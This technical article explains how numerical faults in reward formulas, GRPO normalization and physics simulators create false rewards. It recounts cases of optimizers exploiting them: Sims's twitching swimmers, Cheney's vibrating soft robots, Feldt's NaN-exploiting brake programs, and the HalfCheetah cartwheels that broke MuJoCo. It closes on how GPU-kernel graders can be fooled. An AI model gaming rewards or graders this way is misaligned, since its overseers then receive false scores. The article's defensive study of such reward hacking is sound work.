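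Cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way, looks safer because it always lies between −1 and 1. It is the sum of the products of their entries, divided by both lengths. However, it ignores size, so a robot that drifts a trillionth of a meter in the right direction gets full marks. In low precision it can also leave its range. Take a vector with 100 entries of 0.0001 and compare it, entirely in binary16, with one that has 100 entries of 0.1:

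1. The sum of the products is about 0.001.
2. The second vector's length is 1.
3. The first vector's length should be 0.001. But each squared entry is 10⁻⁸, which binary16 rounds to zero, so the computed length is 0.
4. If the programmer has set a minimum of 10⁻⁶ on the denominator, the similarity comes out at about 1,000 instead of 1.

Without the minimum, the result would have been infinite and a finiteness test would have caught it.

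### Logarithms of probabilities

Logarithms grow slowly, so they reduce the problem. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) examines a reward for an agent with four possible actions: the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct action, minus the logarithm of 1/4, the probability from random guessing. A probability of 0.999 gives a reward of about 1.4, and a probability of 0.001 gives about −5.5. The reward can't exceed log 4, but it has no lower limit, and the paper warns that the largest penalties overshadow the signal from correct predictions. Still, a probability of 10⁻⁹ gives a reward of only about −19, while a reward based on 1/p would reach a billion. In binary32, the logarithm of any positive number is above −104, but a probability too small to represent underflows to zero, and its logarithm becomes −∞.

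Log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so negating it produces a reward with no upper bound. A curiosity bonus of −log p rewards an agent for events to which a model assigns low probability, so the agent gains reward by finding states where that probability underflows.

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). In binary32, the product for 150 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each underflows to zero, while the sum of their logarithms is −104. Even without underflow, one token can change the product greatly. *RLPR* (2025) compares the token probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five, although only one token has changed, perhaps to a synonym. The paper instead uses the average of the token probabilities, which rises from 0.54 to 0.55.

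An unbounded logarithm isn't always harmful. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Ollivier, 2026) compared several likelihood-based rewards, and only the log-probability of a reference answer worked well in every setting tried. Rewards based on the probability itself failed on long answers because the probabilities were vanishingly small. In *Beyond Prediction*, by contrast, the logarithm was added to a task reward, and a weight small enough to limit its worst penalties also shrinks its useful signal.

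Ratios of probabilities are riskier than their logarithms. Some reinforcement learning methods reuse old experience by weighting each sample by its probability density under the current policy divided by its density under an earlier one. *SACn* (2025) measured these ratios at six stages of training and found that some were infinite in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper adds that large finite ratios can destabilize training, and that scaling them down may leave the other samples with almost no influence.

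### How a variance becomes zero, eight or minus eight

Many rewards divide by a standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A popular formula for the variance, mean(x²) − mean(x)², needs only one pass through the data but is prone to catastrophic cancellation.

For example, values near 10,000 might have a true variance of 0.01. Binary32 stores these values to within about 0.0005. But their squares are near 10⁸, where neighboring binary32 numbers are 8 apart. Both terms of the formula are therefore multiples of 8, and so is their difference, which means the formula can't return 0.01. The table shows three pairs of values, with rounding after every operation.

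| Values | mean(x²) | mean(x)² | Computed variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,999.900 and 10,000.100 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 9,999.926 and 10,000.125 | 100,000,512 | 100,000,504 | 8 | 0.0099 |
| 9,999.950 and 10,000.149 | 100,000,992 | 100,001,000 | −8 | 0.0099 |

If the true standard deviation is 0.1, a computed variance of 8 makes the standard deviation 28 times too large. A computed variance of −8 gives NaN when the code takes the square root. To prevent this, a careful programmer might replace negative variances with zero and add 10⁻⁸ before taking the root, but the standard deviation is then 0.0001. If the reward is a trading account's average profit divided by the standard deviation of its balance, and the average profit is $1, the program returns a reward of 10,000 instead of 10.

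An optimizer will tend to move toward this fault, because a steadier balance correctly receives a higher reward until the variance falls below what the format can resolve. Binary64 delays the problem but does not remove it. For the values 10⁹ + 4, 10⁹ + 7, 10⁹ + 13 and 10⁹ + 16, whose sample variance is 30, the one-pass formula in binary64 returns about −171. The daily Sharpe reward above also contains a difference of this form, B − A², but little cancels because daily returns average close to zero.

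The cure is to subtract before squaring. A program that can go through the data twice can compute the mean first and then average the squared distances from it. For data that arrive one value at a time, Welford's method keeps a count n, a running mean and a running total M, and does the following for each new x:

1. Add 1 to n and compute δ = x − mean.
2. Add δ/n to the mean.
3. Add δ × (x − mean) to M, using the updated mean.

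The variance is M/n. For the second pair in the table, δ is 0.199 and the updated mean is 10,000.025. M is then 0.199 × 0.0996 = 0.0198, and dividing by 2 gives the correct variance, 0.0099. The two factors in step 3 always have the same sign, so M can't become negative. M can still be zero when all the values are equal, so a program that divides by the standard deviation needs a guard against division by zero even with Welford's method. In larger programs, finding the subtraction that caused an error is harder than fixing it, and tools such as Fluctuat can trace the error to its source.

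### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

Language-model training often performs this division on the rewards themselves. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes n answers to the same question and the reward code scores each one. The program then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer.

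Now let n − 1 answers earn the same reward r, and let one earn r + δ, where δ is positive.

- The mean is r + δ/n.
- The odd answer is δ(n − 1)/n above the mean, and each of the others is δ/n below it.
- The variance is [δ²(n − 1)²/n² + (n − 1)δ²/n²]/n, which simplifies to δ²(n − 1)/n².
- The standard deviation is therefore δ√(n − 1)/n.
- The odd answer's normalized score is δ(n − 1)/n divided by this, which is √(n − 1).

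The gap δ between the best answer's reward and the others' cancels out, so in a group of 8 the best answer scores 2.65 and the others score −0.38 each, whether δ is 1 or a millionth. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the variance, which lowers the 2.65 to 2.47.

No member of a group of n can score above √(n − 1), however extreme its reward, so dividing by the standard deviation does not produce the kind of spike that 1/d does. The division limits outliers but magnifies noise. Programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, and the size of that constant determines how much the noise is magnified. The table gives the odd answer's score in a group of 8.

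| Gap between rewards | Constant 10⁻⁸ | Constant 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10⁻⁸, one rounding step in binary32 near 0.6 | 1.76 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0039, one rounding step in bfloat16 near 0.6 | 2.65 | 2.46 |

If a neural network outputs rewards in bfloat16, the rewards for two nearly identical answers can round to different values. Neither constant then prevents the program from treating one answer as far better than the other.

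If all the rewards are equal, the formula becomes 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows common practice and sets every normalized score to zero in this case. A program that checks only for a standard deviation of exactly zero can fail to detect equal rewards because of rounding. In binary64, three rewards of 0.1 have a computed mean of 0.10000000000000002 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. All three answers then get a score of −1, so training discourages them all because of a rounding error. Adding 10⁻⁸ to the denominator prevents this.

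Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticized the division for a different reason. Very easy and very hard questions have nearly uniform rewards, so their standard deviations are small and the division gives them extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and a division by answer length. The *TRL documentation* cites the critique and describes a setting that turns the scaling off in Hugging Face's widely used training library. DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but discards groups whose standard deviation is zero (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

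The harm from the division depends on the rewards. When rewards are exactly 0 or 1, a gap between rewards always reflects a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with such rewards, but improved results where rewards were continuous and noisy. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward hacking in image generators to the division, because it exaggerates trivial differences between the scores of similar images.

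*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a worst case from a recommendation task, where the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one answer in a group hits an item that only 1 of 40 people named and the rest hit nothing, it gets the same normalized score as if all 40 had named the item. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of 8, by contrast, the nonzero standard deviations differ by at most a factor of 1.51. One training run with the recommendation reward diverged after about 850 steps, though another model, trained with a control on answer length, did not.

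Even with exact rewards, a correct answer can be a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that the only correct answer in a group of 16 scores √15, or 3.87, even on a four-option question where guessing alone should produce four correct answers on average. GRPO's clipping doesn't reduce this score, because it limits only how far the answer's probability can move in an update. Wang and colleagues gave correct answers a fixed score instead, which raised a small model's average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2 to 36.6, but DAPO reached 36.3 while keeping the division.

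### Protected division and its side effects

Genetic programming evolves formulas or programs by mutation and selection, and a randomly assembled formula will often divide by zero. This problem has been known for decades. John Koza's early solution was *protected division*, which returns 1 whenever the denominator is zero. *Co-evolutionary Probabilistic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2022) still uses this rule, and also returns 0 for the logarithm of zero or a negative number.

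Protected division prevents crashes, but it can still produce spikes. With a numerator of 1, a denominator of 0.001 gives 1,000, a denominator of −0.001 gives −1,000, and a denominator of 0 gives 1. The protected logarithm is more dangerous if someone copies it into reward code. If the reward is log p, a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9, but a probability of 0 scores 0, the same as a probability of 1.

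Evolved formulas can also use the exception as a building block. Under Koza's rule, 0/(x − 3) is 1 when x is exactly 3 and 0 everywhere else. A sum of such terms, each multiplied by the right answer for one training example, would reproduce the training data perfectly and return 0 for any new input. This example is extreme, but *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) describes how genetic programming often exploits the details of protected operators to fit its training data, producing formulas that do badly on new data. The paper instead uses interval arithmetic to reject formulas that could divide by zero anywhere in the expected range of inputs.

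Another option is the analytic quotient, which replaces a/b with a/√(1 + b²). It has no jump, and its size never exceeds that of a. *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (2019) adopted it because earlier work had found that it improves predictions on new data and that protected division does not. However, its results differ from those of ordinary division. For example, 6 divided by 2 becomes 2.68 instead of 3.

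### Choosing a guard for the denominator

Reward designers know what the quantities mean, so they have more freedom in repairing a division than an evolved formula allows. The table compares four repairs of 1/d, assuming that differences below one centimeter don't matter.

| Reward | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.001 | d = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded: 1/d | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10⁹ |
| Added constant: 1/(d + 0.01) | 9.1 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
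| Floor: 1/max(d, 0.01) | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clipped result: min(1/d, 100) | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bounded function: 1/(1 + d²) | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

Adding a constant to the denominator changes every reward slightly, but the reward still increases all the way to the target. The floor doesn't change rewards at ordinary distances, but the reward stops increasing once the arm is within a centimeter. Clipping the result gives the same rewards as the floor for positive distances, but the division happens first, so plain Python still stops with an error at d = 0.

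The bounded function can't spike, but it is almost flat near the target, where the last centimeter adds only 0.0001 to the reward. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) uses this function for a reaching task and adds a separate bonus once the arm is within a small distance of the goal. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) also rewards the goal separately in a grid task, giving it a fixed reward of 3 and applying an inverse-distance formula only to the other squares, which are always at least one step away.

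The size of the constant matters more than the choice among these repairs. Programmers often add 10⁻⁸ out of habit. That prevents division by zero, but 1/(d + 10⁻⁸) can still reach 100 million. The constant should be about as large as the smallest difference that matters to the task, here one centimeter.

Adding a constant to the denominator doesn't prevent division by zero if the denominator can be negative. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) includes the Treynor ratio, which divides a portfolio's return by its beta, a measure of how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The paper notes that the ratio is undefined at a beta of zero and assumes that beta usually stays well away from zero. That is reasonable for a typical stock, but an agent that picks its own portfolio can combine investments until beta is nearly zero. A return of 5% scores 0.05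 with a beta of 1, but 50 with a beta of 0.001. Adding 0.01 to beta only moves the division by zero to a beta of −0.01. A safer replacement for 1/β is β/(β² + c²), where c is a positive constant. It keeps the sign of beta, passes smoothly through zero and never exceeds 1/(2c) in magnitude.

A small constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero can itself round to zero. Binary16 has no positive number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a constant of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero when a program switches to that format. If the denominator is a standard deviation, it also matters whether the constant is added inside or outside the square root. When the variance v is zero, √(v + 10⁻⁸) is 10⁻⁴ but √v + 10⁻⁸ is 10⁻⁸, so adding the constant outside the root allows spikes 10,000 times larger. If cancellation has made the variance −8, both versions return NaN.

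In Python, a floor has the same weakness as a clip, because the order of the arguments determines whether `max` returns a NaN or replaces it. If the simulator returns NaN for the distance, `1 / max(0.01, d)` gives 100, the highest reward available, while `1 / max(d, 0.01)` gives NaN. Here too, the code has to check that the distance is finite before applying the floor.

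## How do physics simulators produce impossible values, and have optimizers exploited them?

Even a well-guarded reward formula returns a false score if the simulator gives it a false position or speed. These false values usually come from the approximations that make simulation possible, and they appear even when rounding is almost perfect. Overflow and NaN often appear only later, after a simulated robot has gained energy that real physics would not allow. Optimizers have exploited this energy since the 1990s, usually without producing any NaN or infinite values.

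### How small time steps create energy

A simulator computes motion in short time steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, assumes that each object keeps its current velocity and acceleration until the next step. Take a frictionless weight on a spring, with position x, velocity v and natural frequency ω in radians per second. Its acceleration is −ω²x, so a step of length h gives:

- new x = x + hv
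- new v = v − hω²x

The energy of a real frictionless spring, per kilogram of weight, is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and it stays constant. Putting the new values into this formula gives:

new E = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²]

Multiplying out the squares produces the terms −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel. The rest simplifies to:

new E = (1 + h²ω²) × E

Every step therefore adds energy, regardless of the weight's position or speed. With hω = 0.1, or about 63 steps per oscillation, each step multiplies the energy by only 1.01. After 1,000 steps, or about 16 oscillations, the energy has grown by a factor of about 21,000, and the weight swings 145 times as far as it should. If the energy starts at 1, it overflows binary32 after about 8,900 steps.

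Many physics engines use a small variation, semi-implicit Euler, which updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position. It is the default in MuJoCo, a simulator widely used in reinforcement learning research. For the spring, this change keeps the energy bounded as long as hω is below 2. Above 2, the motion grows without bound. At hω = 2.1, each step multiplies the size of the swing by about 1.9, and the position overflows binary32 in about 140 steps.

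The frequency ω is the square root of the ratio of the spring's stiffness to the mass, so simulations with stiff connections or light parts are the most likely to explode. Making a robot's foot ten times lighter can make a stable simulation unstable, even if the time step doesn't change.

### Integration error is not rounding error

The factor of 21,000 comes from exact algebra, so a computer with unlimited precision would produce it too. It is the result of *integration error*, the difference between continuous motion and motion computed in steps. Rounding in binary64 would change the result by less than one part in a trillion. People often confuse integration error with rounding error because both can lead to NaN, but they need different fixes.

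| Change to the simulation | Integration error | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter time steps | Shrinks | Often grows, because there are more steps |
| Binary64 instead of binary32 | Stays the same | Shrinks |

For the spring under explicit Euler, halving the time step cuts the energy growth over the same 16 oscillations from 21,000-fold to about 147-fold. Switching from binary32 to binary64 at the original time step leaves the growth at 21,000-fold.

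Rounding can become the larger problem when time steps are very short. Suppose a robot is 1,000 meters from the origin, where neighboring binary32 positions are about 0.06 millimeters apart. At 1 centimeter per second, it should advance 0.01 millimeters in each 1-millisecond step. Each new position rounds back to the old one, so the robot never moves, but its stored velocity doesn't change. It would therefore earn a velocity-based reward while standing still.

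### What happens when objects overlap

Collisions cause the most severe errors, because a simulator that checks for contact only once per step may not detect a collision until the objects already overlap. Many simulators then push the objects apart with a force that grows with the depth of the overlap, like a stiff spring between them.

Suppose a 1-kilogram ball falls about 5 meters onto a floor with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per meter. It hits the floor at 10 meters per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, it moves 10 centimeters per step, so it can be almost that far below the floor when the simulator first detects the contact.

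1. A depth of 0.1 meters gives an upward force of 10,000 newtons.
2. The force accelerates the ball at 10,000 meters per second squared.
3. Over one step of 0.01 seconds, the ball's upward velocity increases by 100 meters per second.
4. The ball leaves the floor at 90 meters per second.

The ball's energy has grown from 50 joules to 4,050, enough to carry it more than 400 meters up. No number overflowed or lost precision. The energy grew because hω exceeds the stability limit: ω is √100,000, or about 316, so hω is 3.16. With a step of 0.001 seconds, hω is 0.316 and the ball bounces at roughly 10 meters per second.

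The size of the push depends on timing. If the simulator first detects the ball 2 centimeters below the surface, the push sends it back up at 10 meters per second, as fast as it arrived. At 5 centimeters, the ball leaves at 40 meters per second, and at 10 centimeters, at 90. A robot that controls when its feet land can learn to get the larger push.

Agents have exploited collisions in MuJoCo too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, retells an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The seekers used the ramps to climb over walls. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to "surf" by standing on a box and moving it beneath them. They could do this because the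 designers let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. A more accurate simulator might have kept the ramp from passing through the wall, but it would not have prevented the surfing.

### Swimmers and soft robots that gained free energy

In 1994 Karl Sims published an experiment in which virtual creatures made of connected blocks evolved to walk, swim and jump. The simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, some creatures learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, which built up integration errors that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

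The spring formula suggests why fast twitching raised scores. With explicit Euler and a step of 0.01 seconds, a part that oscillates once per second gains about 48% in energy each second, while one that oscillates five times per second multiplies its energy by about 12,000 each second. Drag in the water and the limits of the joints would absorb much of this energy, so the figures only illustrate how sharply the error grows with speed. An evolutionary search can find such a fault gradually, because each slightly faster twitch earns a slightly higher score.

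Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault, in the collision code. When the corners of two of a creature's body parts touched in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims fixed both faults, and the creatures then evolved realistic ways of moving.

Nick Cheney and coworkers later evolved soft robots built from small cells, and their simulator chose its own time step to save computation. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps. The exploit worked as follows:

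1. Evolution reduced the robots to only a few cells.
2. The simulator responded with a large time step.
3. The bottom cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision.
4. The simulator pushed them back up with a corrective force.
5. The robots vibrated on this free energy and drifted quickly across the ground.

The designers had, in effect, let the optimizer control the accuracy of its own test. They fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum size of a robot and changing how the time step was calculated.

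Both accounts are brief, and Lehman and colleagues wrote them down years after the events, more than twenty in Sims's case. But Sims and Cheney both contributed to the collection and are among its co-authors. The cases are good evidence that optimizers exploit numerical error in simulators, but they don't show anything about NaN or overflow, because neither account mentions a non-finite value and the creatures would presumably have passed a finiteness test.

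### The aircraft that stopped without any force

The best-known case of an optimizer exploiting an overflow comes from Robert Feldt, who evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft on a runway (*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, 1998). The aircraft hooks a cable attached to tape on two drums. For every 10 meters of cable, the program sets the brake pressure on the drums based on measurements such as the length already unrolled and the speed of the drum.

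The aircraft weighed from 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 meters per second, with at most 88.1 million joules of energy. The program had to stop each one as close as possible to a target distance, within these limits:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 335 meters |
| Force in the cable or tape | 360 kilonewtons |
| Deceleration of the pilot | 2.8 g |
| Force on the aircraft's hook | Depends on mass and speed |

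Stopping from 100 meters per second in 335 meters takes an average deceleration of about 1.5 g, so the task was possible but left limited room for uneven braking.

The simulator, which Feldt had ported from C to Java, advanced in steps of 62.5 milliseconds. The scoring code added up penalties after 25 test landings, and a perfect program scored zero. An aircraft that ran past 335 meters received 80% of the maximum penalty, plus up to 20% more depending on how fast it was still moving. The other limits had similar penalties. Each run evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations.

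Under a heading about floating-point overflow, Lehman and colleagues (2018) report that Feldt expected evolution to need many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The programs made the force on the hook so large that its calculation overflowed. Numbers too large to store "rolled over" to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force, which meant no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, and therefore a perfect score.

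That explanation does not fit floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point force that overflows normally becomes infinite, which would exceed every limit and incur the maximum penalties. Integers can roll over to zero, as in 32-bit arithmetic, where 65,536 × 65,536 gives 0. The explanation is also incomplete, because an aircraft with no force acting on it doesn't slow down, and running past 335 meters carried a heavy penalty. For the score to be perfect, the simulator must have stopped the aircraft anyway or failed to register that it hadn't stopped.

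Feldt's much earlier doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), gives a different explanation, that the simulator did not correctly handle exceptional values from the brake programs. A program that returned NaN in a specific state of the simulation could make the simulator reach its goal "without expending any energy." Soon every program in the population used the trick. Feldt found the fault by tracing a single simulated landing.

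A NaN would explain the perfect score without any rollover. The thesis does not print the code, but suppose that it worked roughly like this:

```
while speed > 0:
    advance_one_step()
if distance > 335:
    penalty += overrun_penalty
if cable_force > 360000:
    penalty += cable_penalty
```

If the brake pressure is NaN, the next force, speed and distance become NaN too. The loop then ends as if the aircraft had stopped, because NaN is not greater than zero. Each later comparison is also false, so the program receives no penalties and gets a perfect score of zero. If the simulator converted the force to an integer, the two accounts could describe the same event, because Java converts NaN to the integer 0.

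The programs could easily have produced a NaN. They could add, subtract, multiply and divide in every run, and use the exponential and sine functions in some. In Java, exp(exp(7)) overflows to infinity, and the sine of infinity is NaN.

Neither of Feldt's papers from the time mentions the exploit, so they do not settle the matter. The 1998 paper warns that an error in the evaluation environment would affect every program, since the environment judges them all. The best of the 80 programs the paper reports failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the average program failed about 1,299. These results look genuine, so Feldt had probably repaired the simulator before those runs. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* then examined 400 programs evolved for the same system. None exceeded the 360-kilonewton limit, and Feldt suggested that a weaker, cheaper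 cable might be enough. That is reasonable, but a simulator that recorded excessive forces as zero would have produced the same count.

The 2002 version deserves more weight because Feldt wrote it about four years after the experiment, rather than twenty, and it includes a specific value. The later version also puts the brakes on an aircraft carrier instead of a runway, which suggests that details had changed in the retelling. But Feldt also co-authored the 2018 collection, so both conflicting accounts come from the same person. In both, an evolutionary search exploited a simulator's failure to handle an exceptional number, and the trick spread quickly. It remains uncertain whether that number was a NaN or an overflowed integer, which matters for prevention because a finiteness test catches a NaN but not an integer that has wrapped around to zero.

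There may be many more such cases, because researchers seldom write about bugs they fix before the real experiment. Feldt remarks that other researchers in evolutionary computation had similar experiences but that few reported them in their final papers.

### The cartwheel that broke MuJoCo

HalfCheetah is a standard reinforcement learning task in which a flat, two-legged robot about a meter long has to run forward. The reward is essentially its forward speed. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that a planner performed so well at this task that it broke the simulator.

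The planner, PETS, trains several neural networks to predict how the robot will move. It uses their predictions to compare many sequences of actions, then carries out the most promising one. Its performance depends on settings such as the learning rate and how far ahead it looks, which Lambert and colleagues let several automatic methods choose. One of these methods, population-based training, runs many copies at once and changes their settings during training, regularly replacing the worst copies with modified versions of the best.

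Tuning raised the final scores about tenfold over settings chosen by experts. Some robots stumbled, flipped over and learned to turn the fall into a cartwheel, then chained cartwheels to go far faster than running allows. The five best in one population averaged about 50,000 points per 1,000-step episode, which corresponds to roughly 50 meters per second (180 kilometers per hour). Then MuJoCo reported: "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0. The simulation is unstable."

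QACC is MuJoCo's list of accelerations, and DOF 0 is the robot's movement along the track. The same message appears for NaNs, infinities and very large finite values, so it doesn't show which occurred. The team describes the failure as an overflow.

The high rewards in this case came from the cartwheels. The numerical error earned no reward and stopped training for the robots that triggered it, so this report treats it as a breakdown rather than a false extreme reward. The team cut off its learning curves once a third of a population had stopped this way. Even so, people often retell the case as an AI cheating by breaking its simulator, and Lambert's Interconnects post *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* notes that it joined DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples.

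It is less clear whether the cartwheels were legitimate. The task asked only for speed, so they broke no rule. But a robot moving at 180 kilometers per hour hits the ground hard and often, which is when a simulator is most likely to add energy by mistake. The published results don't show how much of the robot's energy, if any, came from simulation error.

One tuning method never found the cartwheel because it regularly replaced poor performers with earlier successful versions, which removed the stumbling robots before they could learn to roll. Most of its robots learned to run fast instead and scored about 10,000 points. A search can miss a fault if it has to pass through low scores to reach it.

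A planner can also exploit errors in its own predictions. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which an agent learned to play the video game *Doom* entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made their fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks would fail in the real game. PETS also plans with learned predictions, but Lambert and colleagues scored it in MuJoCo, so overly optimistic predictions could not raise its score by themselves.

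The Interconnects post adds that moving a robot from simulation to the real world removes some of the worst exploits, because physical robots cannot reproduce them. But this check happens only after the training budget has been spent, and it isn't available for purely digital tasks.

### What simulators do with a broken state

MuJoCo checks positions, velocities and accelerations at every step. If it finds a NaN or a value with a magnitude above 10¹⁰, it records a warning. By default, it then returns the robot to the model's default position with zero velocity, sets the clock to zero and continues the simulation. Users can turn this reset off.

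This design suits someone watching a robot on a screen, because the robot simply reappears, but it causes a serious problem for reward code. The reset usually removes the NaN before the reward code can read it, so a finiteness test finds ordinary numbers and passes them. The 10¹⁰ threshold is also so high that it allows a robot to be 1,000 kilometers from its starting point or to move at a million meters per second.

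The software around MuJoCo determines what the optimizer sees next:

- *mujoco-py*, the Python interface that most researchers used until about 2022, turns the warning into an error that stops the program. MuJoCo's current official interface doesn't, so moving old reward code to it can change a crash into a silent reset.
- *dm_control*, Google DeepMind's library of control tasks, raises a physics error after a step with a bad state. Its Composer component can instead end the episode and give a reward of 0 for that step, which is the best available score in a task where every ordinary reward is negative.
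- *MJX*, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors and similar hardware, leaves out the check and the reset. A robot whose position becomes NaN keeps it until the task's own code notices. Many tasks in MuJoCo Playground, a collection built on MJX, end the episode when a position or velocity is NaN, but they don't test for values that are merely huge.
- *Isaac Lab*, NVIDIA's framework for training robots, can cap how fast its physics engine pushes overlapping objects apart. Its settings for some legged robots use a cap of 1 meter per second. The ball in the earlier example left the floor at 90.

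When a simulator runs thousands of robots at once, stopping them all because one has failed would be impractical, so it restarts the failed robot and continues with the others. The restart ends that robot's episode but does not correct its last reward. If the program calculated that reward from the broken state, the learner still receives it.

### When a reset pays

Many walking tasks calculate speed from two positions:

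reward = (new x − old x) / 0.05

Here 0.05 is the time in seconds between the agent's actions. Suppose a robot is at x = −30 meters when the simulation breaks, and the automatic reset puts it at x = 0. The program counts this as moving 30 meters in 0.05 seconds and gives a reward of 600. A robot running well at 5 meters per second gets a reward of 5 per step, so the reset gives as much reward as 120 good steps.

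Whether the agent gains reward overall depends on how it got to −30. The rewards in an episode add up to the final position minus the starting position, divided by 0.05, because the intermediate positions cancel. A robot that runs backward from 0 to −30 loses 600 in reward on the way, and the reset only restores that 600.

| What happens before the reset to x = 0 | Reward before | Reward at the reset | Total |
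|---|---|---|---|
| Runs forward from 0 to 30 | +600 | −600 | 0 |
| Runs backward from 0 to −30 | −600 | +600 | 0 |
| Same, but the program replaces negative rewards with 0 | 0 | +600 | +600 |
| Starts at −30 and breaks the simulation at once | 0 | +600 | +600 |

The last two rows describe ordinary design choices. Designers may replace negative rewards with zero so that early failures don't discourage the agent, and they often start episodes in random positions so that it learns to handle more situations. With negative rewards removed, an explosion can yield a reward much larger than 600. If it throws the robot a kilometer backward before the check triggers the reset, the return to zero yields 20,000.

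Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, adds to the incentive to break the simulation. A robot that has wandered to −30 can walk back at 3 meters per second and collect a total reward of 600 over 200 steps, but a typical discount of 1% per step reduces the value of that reward at the start of the walk to about 260. Breaking the simulation gives the full 600 immediately. A robot starting at 0 would not benefit from running backward first to do this, because the losses come first and count for more.

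This conclusion comes from arithmetic. No published case appears to document an optimizer that learned to exploit such a reset, but the conditions are common enough to justify checking for it.

### Guards for simulated rewards

The simplest protection is to detect the reset, which the program can do by checking MuJoCo's warning counters after each action. If one has risen, the program can treat the run as invalid and score it below every valid run. The simulator's clock also reveals a reset by jumping back toward zero. Reading the robot's velocity directly from the simulator would remove the false 600, but the program would still need to detect the reset, because the episode would continue from the default position as if nothing had happened.

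Range checks catch bad states long before MuJoCo's limit of 10¹⁰ does. If no real robot of this kind could exceed 15 meters per second, a run that reaches 50 needs inspection. The checks should also cover the agent's inputs to the simulator. In Feldt's case, checking that the brake pressure was finite and within the brakes' range would have blocked the NaN before it reached the simulator.

An energy check can detect faults that leave every value finite. A robot's energy of motion and height can increase only by as much as its motors and other outside forces supply. In each step, a motor supplies its torque times the speed of its joint times h. If a swimmer gains 500 joules in a second in which its motors supplied 20, the other 480 came from the simulator. The check would have exposed Sims's swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots, and it could show where the cheetah's speed came from. It would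 also catch both versions of the aircraft story. Stopping an aircraft with 88.1 million joules within 335 meters takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, so a recorded force of zero is impossible. The check needs some tolerance, because even a sound simulation gains and loses a little energy at each contact.

Designers who can't easily calculate energy can rerun the best candidates with half the time step. Scores that depend on integration error or deep overlaps should fall sharply, as the bouncing ball's speed does with shorter steps, while a robust gait should keep most of its score. Tiny differences grow quickly in walking and may make a good robot fall in a single run, but comparing averages over several starting positions reduces this problem. The test takes little compute because only the few highest-scoring candidates need it, and a working exploit is likely to be among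 them.

The optimizer should also have no control over the time step. If a simulator adjusts its accuracy to the design under test, as Cheney's did, the final score should come from a separate run with a small, fixed time step.

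## What numerical faults have graders of AI-written programs and mathematics shown?

Graders of AI-written programs and mathematics must decide whether two rounded results are close enough to count as equal, and a badly chosen threshold can give a worthless answer a record score. The best-documented cases come from programs for graphics processors (GPUs) and from searches for mathematical constructions.

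### How a grader scores GPU code

A GPU *kernel* is a small program that performs one calculation on many numbers in parallel. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark of 250 problems, gives a language model some ordinary PyTorch code and asks for a faster kernel that computes the same thing. The grader then does the following:

1. It runs both programs on the same random inputs, often numbers between 0 and 1.
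2. It compares every entry of the two outputs.
3. If all entries are close enough, it divides PyTorch's running time by the kernel's. A kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 6 scores 3×.

The comparison uses a PyTorch function, `allclose`, which accepts an entry when

|reference − output| ≤ a + r × |output|

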